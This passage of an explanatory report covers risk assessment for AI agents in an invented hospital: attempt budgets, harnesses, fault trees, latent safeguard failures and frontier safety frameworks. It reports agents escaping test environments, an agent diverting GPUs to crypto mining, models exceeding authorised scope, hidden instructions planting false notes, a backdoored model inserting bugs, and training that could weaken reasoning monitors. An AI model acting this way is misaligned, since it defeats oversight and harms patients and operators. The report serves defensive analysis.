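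Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. The last column shows the case where the agent can get out only if a certain setting is wrong, the setting is wrong in one hospital in 50, and each attempt at such a hospital succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate across all hospitals is still 0.002. A hospital that doesn't know its own setting faces only a 2% chance of any success in 1,120 attempts, but if the setting is wrong, about 112 of them will succeed. Correlation therefore makes a success less likely but the bad case much worse. It also limits what a supplier can learn from testing, because no number of runs in a correctly configured environment would reveal the problem. Twenty tests in the hospital's own environment, with different tasks and settings, may reveal more than 1,000 repeats elsewhere.

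The formula gives too low a figure when agents can learn from one another's attempts, as they did on the message board that Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* describes. An agent that can read what dozens of others have tried may have a much better chance than one in 500.

Repeated attempts are also more useful to someone who can tell which one worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers to difficult academic questions many times. Resubmitting raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has succeeded, but a clerk who asks for ten diagnoses may not know which is correct.

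### Larger budgets in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how models' hacking ability changes with their token budget, the amount of text they may read and write before the tester stops them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

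In AISI's earlier tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical knowledge from the person running the model. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, a blog post on these tests, Bowley notes that the best 100-million-token run by Claude Opus 4.6 took about 10 hours and cost about $80. At that price, 1,120 runs would cost roughly $90,000, which the hospital would have to pay if an attacker used a stolen hospital account.

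More compute helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on advanced mathematics by an average of 11.7 points, although the gain varied widely and the test had only 12 problems. On one set of software repairs, where testers already allow about 16 million tokens, raising the budget to 30 million added 0.3 points. On a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The hospital should therefore save its largest token budgets for testing the code-running tool and test letter-drafting with ordinary budgets.

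### The same model with different software

The software around the model, called a harness, can matter even more than the budget. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations, it scored 99.9%. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

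Each result is the best for its harness, and the two come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses used the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98%, so the difference in settings does not explain the gap.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a standard harness for ranking models, but a safety reviewer needs to find out what an agent could do in the hospital, and the standard score could badly mislead them.

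These results also show that spending is a poor measure of capability. With the standard harness, Astra's most expensive run cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%. In December 2024, an earlier OpenAI model, o3, needed 172 times as much compute to go from 75.7% to 87.5% on an older ARC test, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a monthly spending limit is meant to keep an agent's abilities below some level, a free software update could raise them above it.

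### Elicitation and safety margins

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers may improve its instructions, give it better tools, let it use more tokens or train it further on the task. If the model still fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers have not found the right method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A hospital may therefore never learn exactly how its supplier tested.

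Some developers allow for this with a safety margin, setting an alert below the level they consider dangerous so that they have time to act if the model improves after the test. Suppose a supplier decides that an agent able to complete 8-hour hacking tasks is dangerous and sets its alert at 4 hours. A model with a 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens would not trigger the alert. By AISI's estimates, the same model could manage 14-hour tasks at 50 million tokens, so the margin would fail even if nobody improved the model. The supplier needs to test at a realistic budget first and then add the margin for later improvements.

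Hospitals may find it hard to check whether a supplier has done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements made after training. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" and possibly testing more often if progress is fast, but the assessors wanted to know which improvements the developer had tried and what forecasts it had made.

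AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. This could take a lot of compute, because on AISI's cyber tasks each doubling of the budget added only about the same amount to the success rate. AISI also keeps a 2.5-million-token cap on one of its measures because, it says, the models otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The capped time horizon is useful for comparing models, but reviewers should not read it as the most a model can do.

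### Agents that used compute or accounts beyond their task

Agents have also taken compute that nobody assigned to them. The developers of ROME, an agent from Alibaba, found that it had diverted GPU capacity to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Their paper, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, states that this behaviour was neither part of the task instructions nor needed for the tasks.

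A log of the agent's tool calls might not have revealed the mining. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that a list of approved destinations could have flagged ROME's connection if the agent had used a tool that records destinations, but this check would miss GPU use started inside a general command. The hospital should measure usage at the hardware as well as in the agent's log.

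Agents can also use other people's resources. *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, summarises OpenAI's continuing review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI identified four compromised accounts at outside services, one used to relay traffic and another to store data. The hospital's quota wouldn't count anything its agents did on someone else's account, which is another reason to limit the code tool to its short list of approved addresses.

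OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, as measured by the developer's own test, but the zero is hard to interpret without the number of cases. Even with no incidents in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 11 incidents in 1,120 attempts.

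In other cases a person directs the misuse. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes "agent resource hijacking", in which an outsider persuades an organisation's agent to use its GPUs for their own purposes, such as training a personal model. An agent that refuses to hand over a password may still do this work, so a hospital that only checks for leaked passwords would miss the hijacking.

### The compute overhang argument

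Some people who study the long-term effects of AI worry about spare compute on a much larger scale. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The argument, now often called compute overhang, runs as follows:

1. Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it.
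2. When training ends, the developer still has the hardware and can use it to run copies.
3. Many copies can do much more than one.
4. The first very powerful model could therefore arrive in large numbers almost at once, and leave people little time to adapt.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* reports that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs could therefore run 1,000 copies on 30 GPUs each. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware it needs is still expensive, so the first powerful systems remain rare.

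The second premise faces objections about access, money and power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts about 48,000 racks sold across two recent Nvidia systems. Each rack has 72 GPUs, so at 36 GPUs per copy they could run about 96,000 copies. But those racks belong to many owners, who already use them for other work, and no developer could just take them over. A developer that diverted its own GPUs would have to turn away paying customers or delay its next model. Power is a weaker objection. It limits how fast anyone can build more capacity but hardly prevents them from reusing what they have, because a data centre that has just finished a training run already has the electricity.

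The third premise is the least certain. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objects that a huge number of identical copies would achieve much less than specialised models running on the same hardware. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model has to build on its earlier work. On such tasks, a thousand copies are probably much less than a thousand times as useful as one, although they could still be very effective at searching for a single weakness.

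Monitoring could also stop a large group of copies before they did much harm. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment. If so, it blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Usage graphs are less reliable. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI agent kept four GPUs busy most consistently when it was training a model from scratch, but it also used all four for long periods when it was only running a model. A technician could easily mistake one activity for the other from a graph.

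Some people used to argue from overhang that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the best models would always need most of the world's hardware and progress would stay gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this because alignment research is too far behind. The objections about access and money make a sudden worldwide jump less likely, but they offer little protection inside one organisation that already controls its hardware. At the invented hospital, the supplier could replace the model on a Friday and all 1,600 places could be running the new one that evening. The hospital can avoid this by starting each new version on 50 places and adding more over two weeks.

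### Quotas, approvals and tests at full budget

A quota limits how much compute a person or agent can use. On Meng and colleagues' platform, each service checks the agent's permissions and remaining budget before every call. When the money runs out, the platform stops even a training run in progress. The operator can also withdraw one service, such as training, and leave the others available. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and counts any calls the agent makes to its own model against that allowance. The hospital should count these calls too, or an agent could get around its limit by starting other agents.

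A cap on simultaneous agents is not enough, because an account that can run ten at a time can still make 1,120 one-hour attempts in under five days. The hospital could also limit each account to 50 long code-running tasks per day. With p = 0.002 and independent attempts, an attacker would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success on the first day and about a 50% chance after a week. Since the quota mostly gives the security team time, the quota needs an alert for accounts that reach their limit day after day.

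Quotas tend to rise because busy staff ask for more and the IT department wants to help. Separate approval means that someone other than the requester checks whether the tests covered the larger budget before agreeing to it. The invented hospital could cap normal use at 600 agents, 120 more than its usual 480, and require the head of IT security to approve anything higher. Waiting for approval can also cause harm if letters pile up after an outage. To limit that delay, the hospital could agree in advance to a temporary increase to 1,000 agents that expires after a day and applies only to drafting letters, with the code tool switched off. Training a model should always need separate approval.

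The third remedy is to test at the largest budget a user could reach, with the best harness available to them. Only this remedy lets the hospital find out what the agent can do, but the 1,500 runs needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-500 success would cost $120,000 at $80 each. The test also needs the isolation checks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations lacked.

The hospital can reduce the cost of testing by setting the quota first. If no account can use more than 50 million tokens on a task, the reviewers don't need to test at 100 million. They should record in the hazard log the largest token budget they tested and the largest a user can reach. If the second figure is higher, the hospital can pay for more tests or lower the quota.

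## Tracing downstream effects and safeguards that fail unnoticed

The invented hospital's log now lists hazards such as false notes, old conversations and idle agents, most with one or two barriers listed beside them. The reviewers next have to work out how each hazard could reach a patient, how often the barriers would stop it, and whether those barriers still work.

### Working back to causes and forward to consequences

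A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top. Analysts ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stop when they reach something they can count or test. They join the causes with gates. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the causes below it occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the top event is that a patient receives a letter with false information from the agent's memory. The hospital now has an automatic filter that compares each draft with the patient's record, and a clinician reads the draft after that. The top event happens only if the agent uses a false note in a draft, the filter misses the mistake, and the clinician misses it too, so these three events go under an AND gate. The false note has an OR gate below it because it could arise in several ways. In an invented year, the agent files six notes under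 the wrong patient, cuts four short in a way that changes their meaning, and takes two from hidden instructions in referral letters. That makes 12 false notes, and we assume each ends up in one draft.

At an OR gate, analysts can add yearly rates, as here. At an AND gate they multiply, but only one input can be a rate. Multiplying 12 false notes a year by three filter breakdowns a year would give a meaningless number, so the analysts need to know what share of the year the filter is broken.

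Even without numbers, a fault tree lets analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the top event. Here, every set has three members: one kind of false note and two missed checks. If the hospital let the agent send appointment reminders without a filter or a clinician, some sets would have only one member, and those would need attention first.

An event tree runs the other way. It starts with something that has gone wrong and branches at each barrier. If the filter misses 5% of mistakes and the clinician misses 20%, the 12 bad drafts divide like this:

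| Filter | Clinician | Result | Drafts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the mistake (95%) | Sees a corrected draft | No harm | 11.4 |
| Misses it (5%) | Catches it (80%) | No harm | 0.48 |
| Misses it (5%) | Misses it (20%) | Harmful letter | 0.12 |

The hospital could therefore expect a harmful letter about once every eight years.

### Bow-ties and layers of protection

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, here "a draft contains false information from memory". The causes are on the left, with the barriers that prevent the event, such as a rule that the agent must match patients by hospital number. The consequences are on the right, with the barriers that limit them, including the filter and the clinician. A manager can quickly see if nearly all the barriers are on one side. But bow-ties usually leave out the gates, so people can easily assume the barriers are independent.

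Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) takes one path through the bow-tie and asks whether it has enough barriers. Analysts multiply the rate of the starting event by the chance that each layer fails, and compare the answer with a target:

harmful events per year = starting events per year × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × …

A barrier counts as a layer only if it could stop the harm by itself, works independently of the starting event and the other layers, and can pass a test. Suppose the hospital will accept one harmful letter in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. A rate of 0.12 a year is above that limit. Adding a pharmacist who misses 40% of the remaining mistakes would lower the rate to 0.048, just under the limit.

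### Barriers that fail together

The hospital measured the clinician's 20% miss rate before it bought the filter. Drafts that pass the filter now arrive with a green tick, and busy clinicians read them less carefully, so the clinician is no longer an independent layer. If clinicians miss 60% of the mistakes that the filter lets through, the rate of harmful letters becomes 12 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.36 a year, three times the earlier figure, even though the filter is no worse than before. Even with the pharmacist, the rate would be 0.144, almost three times the target.

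The tree should use the chance that the clinician misses a mistake that the filter has already missed. This would probably be above 20% even if clinicians ignored the tick, because the filter removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones. To measure it, the hospital could plant mistakes in drafts that the filter passes, count how many the clinicians catch, and stop those letters before they go out.

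Over-reliance can make barriers fail together. They can also fail together through a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several barriers directly. For example, the filter and the clinician both check drafts against the patient's record, so if the record has the wrong dose, both will approve a letter with that dose.

Adding a second filter may help less than it seems. If each filter misses 5% of mistakes and they fail independently, together they miss 0.25%. But if a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that also affects the other filter, perhaps because both use the same model, together they miss about 0.7%, with 0.5% from shared causes and 0.2% from coincidence. Engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor. It is hard to estimate for AI, but assuming it is zero is usually the worst choice.

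The same problem could affect a developer's overall argument for safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. This is an AND gate, and Anthropic assesses the two conditions separately, with evidence it describes as often independent. But both assessments draw on tests of how well the model can act in secret. If those tests underestimated this ability, Anthropic would be too confident both that the model has no harmful aims and that monitoring would catch it.

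Using different kinds of barrier gives some protection. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to start putting bugs in code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring of the model in use detected it, and its training monitor flagged the training data. This was a single exercise, but a second audit of the same kind would probably have missed the behaviour too.

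### Effects beyond the first victim

An event tree often ends with the first person harmed. To trace effects beyond that point, reviewers can ask who each consequence reaches next, what they will do with it, and whether a correction would reach them. Suppose a hospital's letter to a patient states the wrong dose, and the family doctor receives a copy and enters the dose in the practice's records. The hospital finds the mistake but corrects only its own record. A year later the family doctor refers the patient again, and the referral letter brings the wrong dose back to the hospital. A tree cannot easily show this loop, so reviewers should draw it as a separate flow and add a barrier, such as asking the practice to confirm each correction.

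Other downstream effects come from shared capacity. In the earlier invented example, the agent would act 30 times a day on the false note that a clinic has stopped accepting urgent referrals. If it sent those patients to a second clinic with room for only 20 more a day, the queue there would grow by 10 a day and reach 900 after 90 days. Many people in that queue would have been referred there correctly. Deleting the note would stop the growth, but the second clinic would still need 45 days to clear the queue.

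The reviewers can stop tracing when further consequences would not change what the hospital does. They should record where they stopped, since another organisation may be able to act on the later consequences.

### From one system to society

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to trace risks from a general-purpose model to society. The method builds on probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

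The usual fault trees are probably not enough for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, then combine the failure rates of the parts. Nobody can divide a neural network this way, and an AI system may also fail in a way that nobody put on the diagram.

Their alternative, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, starts with the system's characteristics instead of its parts. Assessors consider its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (the actions its surroundings allow), along with the areas of life where harm could occur. For the invented hospital, they might consider together the agent's ability to write convincing letters, its knowledge of medicines and its access to 2 million records. None of these is a fault, but together they could let someone write very persuasive fraudulent letters to patients.

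Assessors then trace risk pathways forwards from these aspects and backwards from possible harms. A pathway may start inside the model, pass through its interactions with other systems and with its immediate surroundings, and spread through society. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the two ends the hardest to assess, because a model's internal workings are hard to interpret and effects on society are complex. A hospital will therefore probably have its best evidence about the middle of the pathway, where its own tools and staff are, and it should be much less confident about how an error would spread through the health service.

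For each scenario, assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each often spanning a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the approach with unauthorised access to sensitive information, where analysis suggests possible attacks and testing provides data on which ones work. The example does not test how well the method itself works.

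Their argument for the method also relies on its record in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. They concede that no current method can guarantee safety, and that those industries usually have historical failure data and well-understood systems, while AI has neither. Bands make the resulting uncertainty visible but don't reduce it. The hospital could still use the list of aspects to prompt its search for hazards, especially those that arise from combinations, without relying on the report card's total.

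### How long a safeguard can be broken

The filter misses 5% of mistakes when it is running. If it stops running but drafts still arrive with a green tick, every mistake gets through, and this latent failure lasts until someone tests the filter.

Suppose a safeguard fails λ times a year on average, and someone tests it every T years. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so the safeguard is down for the remaining half. Its average unavailability, the share of time it is down, is therefore about λT/2. The exact formula is 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)/(λT), which allows for the fact that a safeguard cannot fail again while it is already broken. At 0.5 failures a year:

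| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact | Days down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% | 78 |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% | 22 |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% | 7 |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 |

The reviewers can use these figures to correct their estimate of the number of harmful letters. A filter that is down 21% of the time and misses 5% of mistakes when it is running misses about 25% of mistakes over the year (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.05).

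| Harmful letters per year | Filter never down | Filter tested monthly | Filter tested yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician misses 20% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Clinician misses 60% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.82 |

The worst figure is 15 times the best, with the same 12 false notes and the same filter.

The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that someone repairs the safeguard at once. If the hospital had tested only whether its export alarm triggered, it would have missed that the alarm's messages didn't arrive. The formula also assumes that failures are random, but software more often stops working because someone changed something, as when the IT department replaced the mail server. The hospital should therefore test a safeguard after every relevant change as well as on a schedule.

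It is better to test two safeguards against the same harm at different times, because each is most likely to be broken just before its test. If two safeguards with this failure rate were tested yearly on the same day, both would be down at once 5.8% of the time, compared with the 4.5% you get by multiplying the average share of time each is down.

### The limits in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, partly because of latent failures. The earlier regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers required inspections for such failures as industry practice, though the regulations did not demand them.

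The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It defines a significant latent failure as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events. The manufacturer must eliminate such failures as far as practical, or else minimize how long they stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the system still meets the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions when analysts assume the latent failure has already happened.

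The rule is stricter where two failures could cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- After any single latent failure, the average probability of a catastrophe from later failures is "remote". A remote event may happen several times over the life of all aircraft of a type, but nobody expects it to happen to each one.
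- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The manufacturer must also include any necessary inspections in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions. MathPages, a personal website, shows with an example why the interval between inspections matters. If a hidden failure occurs seven times in the life of a fleet and lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights with one safeguard missing. If the same seven failures each last 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000 such flights.

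The reviewers can borrow from the rule, even though it doesn't apply to hospitals. To keep the export alarm's average downtime to 1 in 1,000 at 0.5 failures a year, they would have to test it about every day and a half. No security team would do that by hand, but a program could export some made-up records every night and check that the alarm's message arrived. Better still, the alarm could send a routine signal every hour, so that a missing signal would alert the team.

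The reviewers can also assume that a barrier has already failed and estimate how much harm the remaining barriers would let through. Without a working filter, the hospital would send 2.4 harmful letters a year if clinicians missed 20% of mistakes and 7.2 if they missed 60%. If that risk is unacceptable even for a few weeks, the hospital needs another barrier as well as more frequent tests.

### AI safeguards that were off or misapplied

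Anthropic's bioweapon filters missed its contractors' chats for 11 months, an example of a latent failure. The Next Web reports that the gap covered about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. A blog post, *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), attributes the gap to a setting meant for internal testing. Switching off the blocking also switched off the logs that would have marked suspicious exchanges for human review. If this account is right, the same setting disabled both the filters and the logs that might have alerted reviewers to the problem.

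Anthropic later used another model to scan the stored conversations, and staff examined 62 that it had flagged as high risk, excluding those from authorised attack tests. According to the blog post, they found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the filters could easily have been off during a real attempt. A harmless message designed to set off the filter, sent daily through each route to the model, would probably have revealed the gap on the first day.

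A second case involves monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs that it intends to misbehave. This works less well if the program that scores the model in training can see the reasoning, because the model may learn to write whatever scores well. Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the scoring code, but it disclosed in its risk update that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

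Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Such an effect could weaken both halves of the company's safety argument. Anthropic judges that its process errors pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but admits that the same standard of care would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic mentions the incident only briefly in the model's system card and refers readers to the risk update, so a hospital that read only the card would not have learned the 8% figure.

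Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have caught the error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none is about 1 in 4,000. The person checking would still need to know what to look for, and the samples would have to represent all the training tasks.

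An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples. A check of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample, and the team would have needed to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood Research suggests testing for such errors by changing only the written reasoning and seeing whether the score changes, which a program could do many thousands of times. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, although it acknowledges that its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculative.

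The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI has since reported that it accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this when it built an automatic detector and ran it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, but it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. Until OpenAI built the detector, the lack of reported errors was weak evidence that none had occurred.

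Searching old records can reveal a failure long after the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August Anthropic found a January incident from its misconfigured evaluations. It is better to make the failure less likely. Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which should reduce both λ and the time a failure stays hidden.

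### When the numbers help

Some of the hospital's figures are much more reliable than others. If clinicians missed 30 of 50 planted mistakes, their true miss rate would probably be between 46% and 72%. With the other figures unchanged, this gives 0.28 to 0.43 harmful letters a year. The range is wide, but all of it is far above the target of 0.05, so the hospital knows it has to act.

The count of 12 false notes is less reliable. The hospital probably didn't find every false note in its first year, and even if it did, a count of 12 is compatible with a long-run yearly average anywhere from about 6 to 21. The two notes from hidden instructions are the weakest part of the estimate, because attacks have no steady rate. The hospital should assume that such attacks will happen and ask what the barriers would do.

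Comparisons can be sound even when the estimated total is unreliable. Testing the filter monthly instead of yearly prevents about 72% of the harmful letters, whether there are 12 false notes a year or 120. The 72% figure depends on the estimated failure rate, but the hospital can improve this estimate by recording every failure its tests find.

Long chains of estimates need more caution. If four figures could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. An answer such as "0.0137 harmful events a year" would then suggest more precision than the estimate has. A range such as "between one a year and one in 100 years" would reflect the uncertainty better, though it may be too wide to support a decision.

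Anthropic rates most of the protections against each risk pathway as "weak" or "moderate", and the overall risk as "very low". These verbal ratings avoid false numerical precision, but an outsider can't easily check how they lead to the conclusion. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating of a related risk.

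The hypothetical hospital can mark each figure in its log as counted, borrowed or guessed, and name the source. A guess is enough to decide what to measure next, but the hospital should not remove a barrier based on one.

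## Deciding which hazards to keep and which to set aside

Suppose the invented hospital's hazard log now has 300 entries, and a proper analysis of each takes two working days, or 600 days for the whole log. The hospital's three reviewers can each spare 50 days a year, so they can analyse about 75 entries in a year and need a rule for choosing which 225 to set aside, at least for now.

Reviewers can identify hazards as widely as possible and then screen the list by a stated rule, which is what ISO's general process implies and what the hospital is doing. Or they can start from a fixed set of risk categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and look for hazards only within those. The second approach is quicker, but reviewers who use it won't log hazards outside the categories.

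Developers of the most advanced models mostly start from a list of hazards. Anthropic published the first framework that does this in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives some reasons for starting this way. A nuclear plant has one clear use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so the search for hazards has no natural end. Developers also have to prepare for capabilities that no model has shown yet, with few past accidents to learn from. It is easier to start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out what a model would have to do to help.

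The lists leave some room for new hazards. OpenAI planned in its first framework, a 2023 draft, to "go deep" in its chosen categories and to search separately for "unknown unknowns". Some developers also study how people use released models to find unexpected risks.

### How developers choose their categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule. OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

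- **Plausible:** someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
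- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Three categories meet all of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies a second list of "research categories" that each fail at least one criterion, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

The measurability criterion can lead a developer to set aside a severe hazard because it is hard to study. A nuclear attack would pass any test of severity, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the second list, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles such as getting fissile material, which is a better reason.

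OpenAI removed persuasion altogether because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split on the revision as a whole, with some praising the clearer categories and others worried.

These criteria may soon change. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold on 1 September.

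Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no comparable list of criteria. Anthropic limits the policy to "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It then sets four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-resourced teams to develop new ones
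- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that their sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely
- automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, starting with AI itself.

Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Without criteria, an outsider can't easily test whether a new hazard belongs in the policy or explain why an old one doesn't.

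Google DeepMind's framework is one of six that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in June 2025. All six cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum recommends this kind of framework for risks that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater than the risk from existing tools. These criteria are close to OpenAI's but don't include measurability.

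### The EU Code and California's definition

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, considering the model's tendencies, such as making things up, and the conditions of its use, such as how closely people supervise it. For each risk, they write a scenario of how it could happen.

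The word "systemic" limits this wider search. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this part of the Code and includes a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. They explain that the legal definition centers on a link to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers who are unsure how to read the appendix on risk identification should consider the probability and severity of harm as well as that definition. Signatories also accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks, which is useful for harms that grow as more people use a model.

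To comply with the Code, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, a year after dropping the similar category of persuasion from its own list. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A listed category can therefore still get little testing before launch.

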